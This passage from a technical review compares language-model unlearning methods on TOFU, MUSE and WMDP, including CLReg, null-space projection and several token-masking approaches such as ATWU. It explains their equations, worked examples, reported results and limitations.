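Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model and compared the damage to retain text at the same level of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology text. With a weighted form of gradient ascent plus a retain loss, the most separated models suffered about a quarter as much damage as the ordinary model. The ratio was about the same with RMU, though RMU did very little damage to any of the models. The third method trains on retain text while pushing the parameters away from their original values. It did about 1.3 times as much damage to the ordinary model as to the most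 separated ones, but this difference was small compared with the variation between runs.

The articles were the same for all six models, so the forget and retain sets overlapped equally in words, sentence forms and subjects for each model. Text overlap therefore cannot explain why the damage differed by a factor of four. It may still explain why an ordinary model becomes entangled, since training on similar texts tends to produce similar features.

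It is less certain that entanglement itself caused the difference. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed other properties of the models. For example, the procedure also concentrates biology knowledge in a few parameters, which could make that knowledge easier to remove regardless of what happens to the representations elsewhere. For closely related subjects, the ordinary model again suffered about four times as much damage under weighted gradient ascent, but there was no clear pattern under RMU.

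### Pushing forget features away from retain features

If entanglement causes some of the damage, separating the features before or during unlearning should reduce it. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) does this with CLReg, an extra loss that can be added to most unlearning methods.

For each forget text, CLReg makes two slightly different versions of its representation. On TOFU, one version comes from a paraphrase of the question. On MUSE, both come from the same passage, with different parts of the representation randomly switched off. The loss for one forget text and one retain text is:

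$$\ell_{\text{CL}} = -2\tau \log \sigma\left(\frac{s(z_f, z_f^+) - s(z_f, z_r)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here z<sub>f</sub> and z<sub>f</sub><sup>+</sup> are the two versions of the forget text, z<sub>r</sub> is the retain text, s is cosine similarity, σ is the logistic function and τ sets how sharply the loss changes with similarity. Suppose τ is 0.5 and the forget text has a similarity of 0.8 with its other version and 0.7 with the retain text. The loss is then 0.60, and it falls to 0.22 if the similarity with the retain text drops to 0.1. Training therefore draws the versions of a forget text together and pushes them away from retain texts.

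Tang and Khanna prove that a small step on this loss makes a forget representation less similar to a given retain representation if everything else stays fixed. In a real model, the same parameters produce both representations, so the proof does not guarantee that the retain representation stays unchanged. The ordinary retain loss has to help preserve it.

On MUSE's news articles, CLReg greatly reduced the entanglement that remained after SimNPO, as assessed with the same type of measure that Wybitul and colleagues used. The table gives the main results for Llama-2-7B. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are based on word overlap, with recitation compared to the original text and answers compared to the correct answer.

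| | SimNPO | SimNPO with CLReg |
|---|---|---|
| Entanglement | 92.2 | 11.1 |
| Recitation of forget text | 0.245 | 0.040 |
| Answers about forget text | 0.545 | 0.441 |
| Answers about retain text | 0.478 | 0.424 |
| Privacy leakage (target 0) | −90.6 | 88.7 |

The model almost stopped reciting the articles, but it still answered many questions about them, and its answers about the retain text got worse. Privacy leakage changed sign, which means that SimNPO had removed too little and the combination removed too much. An 88% drop in the entanglement score therefore does not mean that the model forgets selectively to the same degree. Results were better on TOFU, where CLReg improved forgetting under SimNPO and raised utility from 0.673 to 0.698 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

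To check whether separation itself helps, Tang and Khanna first trained a model with CLReg and the retain loss but no forget loss, then ran SimNPO or NPO unchanged. With SimNPO, the combined score for forgetting and utility was 0.771, compared with 0.734 for a run of the same total length without CLReg. With NPO, it was 0.704, compared with 0.654. But the first stage had already halved a measure of how easily the forget text can be extracted, from 0.890 to 0.434, so part of the later gain may come from this early forgetting rather than from easier separation.

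CLReg adds one forward pass to each training step, which lengthened training on TOFU by 34–49% for most methods and by about 85% for UNDIAL. CLReg can also degrade the model's answers about the forget set. At the standard strength, the model often repeated itself, and a classifier's average probability that these answers were clean text fell from 0.87 to 0.59. At 30% of that strength, the answers were as clean as without CLReg, and the combined score still improved.

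The forgetting only partly survived retraining. Tang and Khanna retrained the unlearned TOFU models on 40 of the 400 forget examples, and SimNPO without CLReg lost more than half of its forgetting within 32 steps. CLReg slowed the recovery for SimNPO and gradient difference but not for NPO, which recovered little with or without it. By 64 steps, the models with and without CLReg had recovered to similar levels.

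Repeated unlearning requests led to another trade-off. Over four successive requests on MUSE news, SimNPO's score on retain questions fell by 37% without CLReg and by 3% with it. But forgetting with CLReg became weaker with each request, and the combined scores ended close together, at 0.489 with CLReg and 0.460 without. The gentler setting that kept answers clean on TOFU lost 87% of its score on retain questions in this test.

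### Changing only directions that retain text does not use

Null-space projection restricts the update rather than moving the forget features. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* uses it in a method called UUE, which inserts a small adapter matrix U into several middle layers of the model. At first, U leaves every representation unchanged. Unlearning then adds an update ΔU to it while the rest of the model stays frozen.

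Let the columns of H<sub>r</sub> be the representations of retain tokens at one layer. If ΔU H<sub>r</sub> is zero, the update leaves all of them unchanged. UUE achieves this approximately in three steps:

1. Calculate the eigenvectors of H<sub>r</sub>H<sub>r</sub><sup>⊤</sup>. These are directions in the space of representations, and each eigenvalue shows how strongly the retain text uses that direction.
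2. Keep the directions whose eigenvalues are below a threshold γ, and call the matrix of these directions W.
3. Multiply every update by N = WW<sup>⊤</sup>, which removes its effect on all other directions.

The remaining change to the retain representations has an upper limit:

$$\|\Delta U N H_r\| \le \sqrt{\gamma}\,\|\Delta U N\|$$

Suppose a space has only two directions and the retain representations are (2, 0) and (3, 0). They use only the first direction, so N allows changes only along the second. A forget representation of (1, 1) can change through its second number without affecting the retain text. But a forget representation of (1, 0) lies entirely in the direction the retain text uses, so the update cannot change it. The projection therefore protects retained knowledge by leaving unchanged whatever part of the forget knowledge uses the same directions.

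UUE moves each forget representation, within the allowed directions, towards the opposite of a representation that would make the original answer more likely. This has an exact solution, so the final update needs no repeated training steps.

On the 1% TOFU task with Phi-1.5B, UUE cut the word overlap with the forgotten answers from 0.95 to 0.32, while the overlap on retain answers fell only from 0.929 to 0.923. A retrained model scored 0.44 on the forgotten answers, so UUE removed more than retraining would. Forget quality was 0.054 with Phi-1.5B, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and 0.027 with Llama-2-7B. On the 5% task, it was below one in a million for both models.

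Hazardous knowledge was harder to isolate. In Zephyr, UUE lowered WMDP accuracy from 64.5% to 37.0% in biology and from 44.5% to 33.8% in cybersecurity, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy from 60.8% to 48.7%. Dang and colleagues' Adaptive RMU lowered WMDP accuracy further in the same model and reduced MMLU accuracy much less. In the larger Yi-34B-Chat, UUE lowered MMLU accuracy only from 72.6% to 71.0%, but biology accuracy was still 45.2% after unlearning.

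The threshold γ controls how much of the forget knowledge can change. On the 1% TOFU task, lowering γ from 0.01 to 0.001 weakened forgetting slightly and hardly affected utility. Raising it to 0.1 added almost no forgetting but lowered utility from 0.520 to 0.504. The guarantee also covers only the retain texts used to calculate the projection. Using far fewer Wikitext passages lowered both utility and performance on the retain set. This limited coverage may help explain the loss on MMLU, which tests much that no sample of retain text can cover.

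UUE took less time than every method the paper compared it with, and calculating the update accounted for only 5.5% of that time. But some of its answers to forget questions were incomplete or incoherent. The knowledge also remains in the frozen model, so anyone with access to the weights can recover it by removing the adapters.

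## How do unlearning methods choose which tokens to forget?

Null-space projection limits which directions inside the model an update can change. A token mask instead limits which words of the forget text drive the update. Yüce and colleagues write the general objective as:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, z) = \sum_{x \in D_r}\sum_{t} \ell_r(x_t \mid x_{<t};\theta) \;+\; \sum_{x \in D_f}\sum_{t} z_{x,t}\,\ell_f(x_t \mid x_{<t};\theta)$$

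The mask z<sub>x,t</sub> is a number from 0 to 1 for token t of forget text x. If every z is 1, the objective is the ordinary one. A token with z = 0 adds nothing to the forget loss, but the model still uses it as context for the tokens that follow.

One TOFU question asks which genre the Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim mostly wrote in. Treating each word as one token, a good mask for the answer would be:

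| Bahraini | author | Aysha | Al-Hashim | predominantly | wrote | in | the | genre | of | Love | Inspired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The mask assigns 0 to the name because the question already contains it. Gradient ascent with this mask directly lowers the probability of two words instead of twelve. NPO and SimNPO score the answer as a whole, so the mask has to weight the tokens' log-probabilities before the loss combines them.

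A deletion request doesn't specify which tokens to forget, and labeling them by hand is slow. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for TOFU in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, with four people reviewing each question and answer. They gave important tokens a weight of 0.7 and all others 0.3, and compared this with weights that shrink as a token becomes less probable. When Llama-2-7B had to forget 1% of the authors, the hand labels left more of the retained text extractable (0.41 against 0.39), but also more of the forget text (0.09 against 0.06). The paper's discussion contradicts these figures, ranking the two methods the other way round on both measures. The hand labels were therefore not clearly better than the probability-based weights, which ignore meaning. Multiplying the two kinds of weight gave the best retention, 0.43, with 0.06 of the forget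 text still extractable.

### Comparing two models

Before researchers wrote the problem as a mask, Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to separate the content of the novels from their ordinary English. They noticed that if the text contains "My name is Harry", gradient ascent on "Harry" damages the model's grasp of "my name is". Suppressing "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend has a different drawback, because the model just switches to "Hermione". They therefore trained the model towards the words it might have predicted without having read the books:

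1. Train a copy of the model further on the books. This "reinforced" model leans towards Harry Potter words even in neutral sentences.
2. Have GPT-4 list names and expressions peculiar to the books, with a generic replacement for each, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". The final dictionary had about 1,500 entries.
3. Replace these terms in the text and run the original model on the result, which gives a score v<sub>base</sub> for every possible next token.
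4. Run the reinforced model on the unchanged text, and lower the score of every token that it favours more strongly:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{base}} - \alpha\,\max(0,\; v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{base}})$$

5. Take the token with the highest remaining score as the new label, and train the original model to predict it after the original text.

Eldan and Russinovich used α = 5. Suppose that after "he saw", "Ron" scores 8 in the original model and 10 in the reinforced one, while "a" scores 6 and 5. The score of "Ron" drops to −2 and that of "a" stays at 6, so "a" becomes the label. At most structural tokens, the new label should be the word already in the text, so training changes the prediction little. The method also used a mask to exclude some tokens from the loss. It skipped a listed name when it appeared again in the same block of text, because otherwise the model learned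 to write sentences in which Harry introduces himself as Jon.

After 120 training steps on a Llama-2-7B chat model, a score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, and none of seven general benchmarks fell by more than 2.6 points. Without the dictionary, the method failed on prompts as basic as one asking for Harry's best friends, because the original model often gave such names scores so high that further training on the books could hardly raise them. With the dictionary alone, familiarity fell as far, but scores on the general benchmarks fell more.

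*The Boy Who Survived* (2024) later reported that Harry Potter was harder to remove than these results suggested. Eldan and Russinovich doubted that the method would work as well on non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names and often conveys ideas that aren't tied to any single expression.

Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, compare two assistant models that know different parts of the data. Usually one has learned all of it and the other only the retain set. Their method, Selective Unlearning, selects a token if the two assistants disagree about it by more than a threshold γ:

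$$z_t = 1 \quad\text{if}\quad \left|\,p_{\text{all}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - p_{\text{retain}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\right| > \gamma$$

This avoids the difficulty with well-known names, because an assistant model that was not trained on the forget set has no basis for predicting them. The reported results use a γ of 0.8 or 0.9. The forget loss then covers a window of five tokens around each selected token to remove the whole phrase.

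The assistants can be very simple. On TOFU, Wan and colleagues used 3-gram models, which predict each token from the two before it by counting, and on MUSE's news articles they used 5-gram models. The largest took up about 20 megabytes. A 3-gram model has an obvious blind spot. Suppose "genre of" occurs 50 times in the full data and "Love" follows it once. The assistants then give "Love" probabilities of 0.02 and 0, which is far too small a gap to select it. But if "of Love" occurs only in the forget set, they give "Inspired" probabilities of 1 and 0. The method selects "Inspired", and the window brings in "Love" along with the structural token "of". (In the published pseudocode, a later line removes the tokens after the selected one again, unless the method has selected them too, so the window reaches only backwards.)

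The table gives the results on MUSE news. Gradient difference is the fairest comparison for Selective Unlearning, which combines the same two losses and adds the mask.

| | Recitation of forget text | Answers about forget text | Answers about retain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gradient difference | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Selective Unlearning, n-gram assistants | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
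| Selective Unlearning, language-model assistants | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The mask preserved slightly more of the knowledge the models were meant to retain, but they still lost about two thirds of it. MMLU accuracy was 26% with n-gram assistants, 19% with language-model assistants and 21% with gradient difference, all close to guessing. On TOFU, the mask raised the score for retained authors from 0.39 to 0.44 or 0.48, but the scores for real authors and world facts fell. When asked about forgotten material, the models produced strings such as a long row of the letter S, whereas a retrained model gives fluent wrong answers.

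### Asking a language model to label the words

A language model can also read the question and answer and mark the words to forget. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, told GPT-4o to list the words that directly answer the question and to leave out the author's name unless the question asks for it. Three runs on the same TOFU questions largely agreed. For each pair of runs, 87% to 91% of the words that appeared on either list appeared on both.

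The Harry Potter texts in MUSE were too long for GPT-4o, so Zhou and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small model that predicts missing words. They hid each word of the answer in turn and had DistilBERT predict it from the rest, labelling the word general if the prediction was correct and unwanted if it was wrong. This measures how hard a word is to predict, which is only loosely related to whether it is secret. If DistilBERT predicts "mainly" where the text has "predominantly", a harmless adverb is labelled unwanted. On TOFU, GPT-4o's labels gave better results than DistilBERT's.

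Masking alone did not preserve the model's utility, even with good labels. When Zhou and colleagues applied NPO only to the unwanted words, the model still lost 74% of its utility. Its loss on the general words rose during training even though the forget loss excluded them, presumably because they share parameters with the unwanted words.

Their framework, Targeted Information Forgetting, deals with this in two ways. It goes on training the model to predict the general words ȳ of each forget answer, and it replaces NPO with a loss on the raw scores of the unwanted words ŷ:

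$$\ell = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{i}\left(s_i^{\text{ref}} - s_i^{\theta}\right)\right) - \log p_\theta(\bar{y} \mid x)$$

Here s<sub>i</sub> is the score of an unwanted token before the model converts all scores into probabilities. A token's probability can fall because its own score falls or because other tokens' scores rise. NPO allows both, which can distort predictions unrelated to the secret. The new loss rewards only a fall in the token's own score.

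The table shows results for forgetting 5% of TOFU's authors with Llama-2-7B, whose utility was 0.76 before unlearning. TPO is the combined loss above.

| Method | Forget quality, no mask | Forget quality, mask | Utility, no mask | Utility, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| SimNPO | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| TPO | – | 0.96 | – | 0.67 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
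| SimNPO with retain loss | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| TPO with retain loss | – | 0.80 | – | 0.70 |

Without a retain loss, most of the gain in utility came from the changed losses. Training on the general words is in effect a small retain loss whose data comes from the forget set. This is riskier than an ordinary mask because the model is trained further on any secret word the labeller misses, whereas a mask would only leave that word out of the forget loss.

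The mask's effect also varied between models. In Llama-3.2-3B, again without a retain loss, the mask lowered NPO's forget quality from 0.63 to 0.02. On MUSE news, TPO with a retain loss scored 54.7 on questions about the forget set, compared with 63.7 before unlearning and 31.7 after retraining, so the model still had much of the knowledge. Yüce and colleagues also point out that labelling with an outside company's model may expose the private text that someone has asked to delete.

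### Using the model's own uncertainty

The model being unlearned may itself hold clues to which words matter. After "in the genre", it can be nearly sure of "of", but many words could follow "in the genre of". Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, measure this uncertainty with entropy:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t})\,\log p_\theta(v \mid x_{<t})$$

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy can differ even when the correct token has the same probability. If the correct token has probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 when one other token has the remaining 0.5, and 2.65 when fifty other tokens share it equally.

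A token's weight is its entropy divided by the average token entropy in the answer. Four tokens with entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.6 get weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 3.2. Unlike the values in an ordinary mask, these weights can exceed 1, and they sum to the number of tokens. The method recomputes the weights from the current model as unlearning proceeds.

Koh and colleagues compared entropy weights with NPO on the task of forgetting 10% of TOFU's authors.

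| Model | Forget quality, entropy | Forget quality, NPO | Utility lost, entropy | Utility lost, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.47 | 0.08 | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.01 | 0.47 | 1.8% | 6.3% |

The token weights clearly helped, since gradient ascent without them had a forget quality below 0.003 on all three models. With the weights, the average probability of the secret words in the 1B model fell from 0.957 to 0.415, the same as in a retrained model. But the weighted method missed the usual 0.05 threshold for forget quality on the largest model, where NPO passed it easily. Koh and colleagues also have to tune how much they flatten or sharpen the model's probabilities before computing entropy, because the best setting changed with the size of the forget set.

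The connection between uncertainty and secrecy is weakest for the facts that most need removing. A model that has memorised "Love Inspired" is almost certain of it, so its entropy there is low, and the method has to rely on small differences between tokens that are all nearly certain. Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, make the same point and therefore add a test of context. Their method, TokenUnlearn, works as follows on TOFU:

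1. Record the log-probability of each token in the answer, given the question.
2. Hide all the nouns in the question and record the log-probabilities again.
3. Take the size of the change for each token. If hiding the nouns lowers the probability of "Love" from 0.9 to 0.01, the change is 4.5. If it lowers "of" from 0.99 to 0.95, the change is 0.04.
4. Rescale the changes and the entropies to run from 0 to 1 within each text, and add them with weights of 0.7 and 0.3.
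5. Apply the forget loss only to the top 20% of tokens.

A memorised answer scores highly if the model can't recall it without the question's nouns. A name that the answer merely repeats from the question presumably scores highly too, because it is hard to predict when it is hidden in the question. Selecting a fixed share of tokens also doesn't suit every answer. In the twelve-word answer about Aysha Al-Hashim, 20% is about two words, which is the right number, but an answer that lists six books would need a larger share.

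On TOFU with Llama-2-7B and NPO, the mask lowered the extractable share of forget text from 0.21 to 0.08 and raised that of retain text from 0.47 to 0.66. Selecting 10% of tokens left some knowledge in place, while selecting 60% caused much of the same damage as an unmasked loss. The mask improved forgetting less on WMDP. With NPO, it lowered biology accuracy from 34.7% to 32.8% and raised MMLU accuracy by 2.1 points. With gradient ascent, it lowered biology accuracy from 42.2% to 42.1% and raised MMLU accuracy by 0.7 points.

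Wu and Zhou also prove that selecting tokens makes the update more precise, by a factor that grows with the share of tokens left out. The proof assumes that the average gradients of secret tokens all point in directions useful for forgetting, and that the average gradients of other tokens are at right angles to those directions. These assumptions exclude most of the problem in a model where the two kinds of token share parameters.

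### Do better masks mean better unlearning?

Yüce and colleagues learn the mask during unlearning from its conflict with the retain loss. They also tested several masks from outside the objective on the same model, Llama-3.2-1B, with 10% of TOFU's authors to forget. They used labels from Zhou and colleagues to check how often each mask ranked a secret token above another token in the same answer; chance is 50%. Unlearning quality is the percentage drop in a language model's rating of the forget answers, in the worst of several wordings, minus the percentage drop for the retain answers.

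| How the mask is set | Correct ranking | Unlearning quality |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between two language models | 54–63% | 27.2 |
| Gap between two n-gram models | 54–63% | 39.7 |
| Nouns only | 67–68% | 35.4 |
| Entropy | 67–68% | 39.4 |
| The labels themselves | – | 39.5 |
| No mask, gentler loss | – | 41.5 |
| The labels, gentler loss | – | 86.2 |

All rows use plain gradient ascent except the noun mask, which has its own loss, and the last two, which use a gentler loss that pushes less on a token as its probability falls. With plain gradient ascent, the labels used as the standard of accuracy did no better than counting n-grams, and slightly worse than the gentler loss with no mask. Combined with the gentler loss, the same labels more than doubled the score. Plain gradient ascent presumably pushes even the right tokens too far, so the choice of tokens matters only when the loss limits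 how far they are pushed.

Entropy did better in Koh and colleagues' own comparison, which used hand labels from Yang and colleagues instead of GPT-4o's labels. It beat every rival by at least 0.06 on a similar ranking measure. A mask's measured accuracy therefore depends partly on which labels of secret words it is scored against.

### Hiding words at random

In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) effectively ran a control for all these methods. They hid a random 30% of the tokens in each WMDP biology text, then applied RMU to Zephyr as usual.

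| Forget text | Biology accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.9% | 58.1% |
| Complete | 32.3% | 56.9% |
| 30% of tokens hidden | 33.8% | 56.3% |

Unlearning on text with some words hidden worked almost as well as unlearning on the complete text. The questions that the two unlearned models failed overlapped by more than 93%. NPO gave a similar result on the Harry Potter books, where the score on questions about the forget set was close to zero whether or not words were hidden. Forgetting on WMDP became noticeably weaker when more than 30% of the words were hidden.

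To explain this, Wang and colleagues had a language model pick out the words most relevant to biosecurity. Random hiding left 89% of them in the text. That is more than the 70% expected if each occurrence were counted separately, so a repeated word may have been counted as surviving if any of its occurrences did. Unlearning on the selected words alone removed about as much hazardous knowledge as unlearning on the full text. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similar result for whole documents. Randomly chosen parts of the WMDP and MUSE forget sets worked about as well as the complete sets, and the paper also suggests keywords as the reason.

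A mask for WMDP can therefore miss many of the dangerous words without much loss of forgetting. It may still need to exclude harmless words precisely, since the usual argument for a mask is that including them damages retained knowledge. The experiment does not test this. Random hiding removes structural and forget-specific tokens at the same rate, so the remaining text has the same mixture as before, and there was no reason to expect less collateral damage. A better test would compare retained knowledge under a chosen mask and a random mask of the same size.

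How many missed words a method can tolerate also depends on how often the data repeats each fact. Suppose the mask has an independent 30% chance of missing each mention. It will miss a fact that appears once 30% of the time, but it will miss every mention of a fact that appears five times only 0.2% of the time. WMDP's biology papers cover the same subjects repeatedly, but a request to delete one person's address may concern a single sentence, where one wrong zero in the mask leaves the address untouched.

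### Secrets that a mask misses

Some words are sensitive only in context. In TOFU, the author Carmen Montenegro has a mother who worked as a "Waiter/Waitress" and a father who was an optometrist. The word "waiter" is not private in itself, so a list of sensitive terms would not include it. Koh and colleagues show that masks based on nouns or named entities tend to highlight names repeated from the question, while a mask based on entropy selected "Wait" and "Opt", the beginnings of the two occupations.

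Even when a method selects the right word to forget, unlearning it can still damage retained knowledge. The forget loss lowers the probability of "Waiter" after words such as "her mother worked as a", which could also appear in text about a retained author's mother. The damage should be greatest if that mother was a waiter too.

Other facts contain no secret word. A baker's unpublished method might be "let it rest overnight, fold it twice, then wait again before it goes in". Every word is common, and only their order and combination are secret. A mask that selects only rare or surprising words would miss the method, and one that selects the whole sentence would no longer be selective. Zhou and colleagues name WMDP as a case where knowledge is spread over many words, and say that their method may not suit it. Wu and Zhou expect their scores to be less precise when a text conveys facts through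 pronouns or implicit references, because the method relies on hiding nouns. Masks bring small gains in forgetting on WMDP, which fits both warnings. In Koh and colleagues' tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, entropy weights lowered biology accuracy to 36.5%, compared with 39.8% for plain gradient ascent, when both had lost about ten points on MMLU. A mask of named entities did as well as the entropy weights.

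A mask can also select the secret word but miss the words that reveal it. One of Wang and colleagues' damaged texts reads "severe acute respiratory *** (SARS)", and anyone who knows the abbreviation can fill the gap. The clues may have helped in that experiment, because unlearning acted on them too. A mask on the loss instead exempts such clues from unlearning. For example, a forget text might say that an author's father was an optometrist who spent his days fitting glasses. If the mask selects only "optometrist", the model can learn to avoid the job title and still describe the job.

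This may explain why Yüce and colleagues found that the noun mask nearly matched their own method on one measure but scored far lower on another. On a test of how well the model reproduces the original answers, the gap between retain and forget text was 0.712 for the noun mask and 0.717 for their method. When a language model also judged the answers to reworded questions, the noun mask scored 35.4 and their method 78.1.

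## Can the conflict with retained data show which tokens to forget?

A model can stop writing "Love Inspired" in answers about Aysha Al-Hashim and still answer questions about every other author. But if it stops writing "of" after "in the genre", its answers about other authors are likely to get worse. Yüce and colleagues use this difference to define forget-specific tokens as those the model can suppress while staying close to its best performance on the retain set. Their method, Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU), learns the token mask from the unlearning objective, without labels, a parser or a second language model.

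### Defining retain conflict

Let R(θ) be the total retain loss of a model with parameters θ, and let R* be the lowest value it can reach. For each token i in the forget set, ℓ<sub>i</sub>(θ) is the forget loss on that token, and ℓ<sub>min</sub> is the lowest value the forget loss can take on any token. The retain conflict of a set A of forget tokens is:

$$\kappa(A) = \min_{\theta}\left[\,R(\theta) - R^{*} + \sum_{i \in A}\left(\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_{\min}\right)\right]$$

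The difference R(θ) − R* measures how much retain performance the model loses, and the sum measures how far it falls short of full suppression. Neither can be negative. Minimizing over θ gives the best compromise between them, so a conflict of zero means that a single model can fully suppress every token in A without losing any retain performance. Adding a token to A can never lower the conflict.

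The definition needs a forget loss that is bounded below. The loss in plain gradient ascent is not, so ℓ<sub>min</sub> would be minus infinity. The conflict of a single token, κ<sub>i</sub>, cannot exceed the full range of the forget loss, because the model can always keep its best retain performance without forgetting the token.

### Why the joint minimum selects the right tokens

Yüce and colleagues assume that the forget tokens divide into a forget-specific group F and a structural group S, with a gap between them. For some ε ≥ 0 and δ > 0:

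$$\kappa(F) \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa_i \ge \varepsilon + \delta \;\;\text{for every } i \in S$$

Suppressing all the forget-specific tokens together reduces performance on the retained data by at most ε, while suppressing any one structural token reduces it by at least δ more.

Measuring each token's conflict directly would take a separate optimisation of the whole model for every token. Yüce and colleagues instead search for the parameters and the mask together. If the forget set has N tokens and the mask must select a share ρ of them, the problem is:

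$$\min_{\theta,\,z}\;\left[R(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\right] \quad\text{with } z_i \in \{0,1\},\;\; \sum_i z_i = \rho N$$

The budget ρ rules out trivial masks. The forget loss in ATWU is never positive, so without a budget, a mask that selects every token would always give a total at least as low as any other mask.

ρ* is the true share of forget-specific tokens. According to the recovery theorem, every solution with the lowest total selects only forget-specific tokens if ρ is at most ρ*, and selects all of them if ρ equals ρ*.

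The proof starts from the lowest possible total for a mask that selects the set A, which is R* + ρNℓ<sub>min</sub> + κ(A). The first two terms are the same for every mask of the required size, so the best mask is the one with the least conflict. A mask that stays within F has a conflict of at most ε, while any mask that selects a structural token has a conflict of at least ε + δ.

Suppose the forget text is "of Love Inspired", each word is one token, and the budget is two tokens. The conflict values below are invented and scaled so that the forget loss on one token has a range of 1.

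| Selected tokens | Retain conflict |
|---|---|
| Love | 0.1 |
| Inspired | 0.1 |
| of | 0.9 |
| Love, Inspired | 0.2 |
| of, Love | 1.0 |
| of, Inspired | 1.0 |

The assumption holds with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.7, and the joint minimum selects "Love" and "Inspired". It would select only one of those two words if the budget were one, and would also have to select "of" if the budget were three.

For a real forget set, the assumption is very demanding, because the total shortfall in suppression across all the forget-specific tokens must be less than the range of the forget loss on one structural token. If there are 4,000 forget-specific tokens, their average shortfall must be below one four-thousandth of that range. Selection can still succeed when the assumption fails, as long as every other set of the same size has a higher conflict, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

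### How ATWU learns the mask

ATWU replaces the zeros and ones with scores between 0 and 1. A linear scorer calculates each score from the token's representation h<sub>i</sub> inside the model:

$$z_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i)$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and w is a list of learned weights. Because all tokens share w, the scorer has to find a pattern that forget-specific tokens have in common instead of memorising a score for each. The full objective is:

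$$\alpha R(\theta) + \gamma\sum_i z_i\,p_i^{\,\beta z_i}\log p_i + \lambda_H\sum_i H(z_i) + \lambda_\rho\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i - \rho\right)^2$$

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of forget token i, and α and γ weight the retain and forget losses. The entropy H(z<sub>i</sub>) = −z<sub>i</sub> log z<sub>i</sub> − (1 − z<sub>i</sub>) log(1 − z<sub>i</sub>) is highest at a score of 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so its penalty pushes scores towards a clear decision. The last term keeps the average score near the budget. Training works as follows:

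1. Set w to zero, which gives every token a score of 0.5.
2. Hold the scores fixed as weights and train the model on the retain loss and the weighted forget loss.
3. After every five model steps, freeze the model and update the scorer on the weighted forget loss and the two penalties.
4. Repeat for ten passes through the data on TOFU, or five on RWKU.

In tests with an earlier version of the code, the net score (forgetting minus damage to retained answers) depended on how often the scorer was updated. It was 66.6 with an update every five steps, 63.4 with one every ten, and 31.1 with one at every step. Training the scorer and model simultaneously gave 35.4. The budget penalty was the most important penalty. Without it, the scorer's outputs stayed close to uniform and the model forgot much less.

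Yüce and colleagues also prove that sufficiently large penalties make the relaxed problem equivalent to the original one. But in their proof, λ<sub>ρ</sub> must exceed a threshold that grows at least as fast as the square of the number of forget tokens, and the experiments used λ<sub>ρ</sub> = 15. The proof also allows each token's score to be set separately, while ATWU computes all scores with one linear scorer.

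The forget loss builds on p<sup>β</sup> log p, a gentler form of gradient ascent that has a minimum at p = e<sup>−1/β</sup>. With β = 7, the value chosen for TOFU, that minimum is at a probability of 0.87 for a token with a score of 1, so a model that always writes the most likely token would still write it. The strong forgetting in the results therefore suggests that training overshoots this point or that the code treats p<sup>β</sup> as a constant. Koh and colleagues hold p<sup>β</sup> constant in an earlier version of this weighting, which lets gradient ascent continue at a decreasing rate. In that case, the loss has no floor of the kind the theorem requires.

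### What the scorer responds to

The retain loss contains no scores, so it does not directly affect the scorer's updates. A conflict can affect the scorer only through the forget losses, after the model has trained on both objectives. If retain training keeps restoring one token while another stays suppressed, their forget losses will differ, and the scorer can use that difference.

Yüce and colleagues' tests fit this account. When they trained the scorer on the original model, which had memorised all the forget answers, it failed to find the secret words because the model predicted almost every token perfectly, leaving little to distinguish them. The same procedure found most of an answer's secret words, including parts of a name, when applied to a model trained only on the retain set. The scores may therefore measure what a model without the forget data would fail to predict, which is related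 to retain conflict but not identical to it.

The scorer does not have to keep learning once it has found the pattern. Using the earlier code, Yüce and colleagues froze a finished scorer and restarted unlearning from the original model. The net score was 71.6, slightly better than with a scorer learned during the run. With a frozen scorer trained only on the original model, the net score was 26.1.

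A trained scorer also gave high scores to the informative words in two new examples about real people, such as "swimming" in an answer about Michael Phelps. This suggests it learned what an answer to a factual question looks like. But two examples in TOFU's style cannot show whether the scorer would work on other kinds of text.

### Results on TOFU and RWKU

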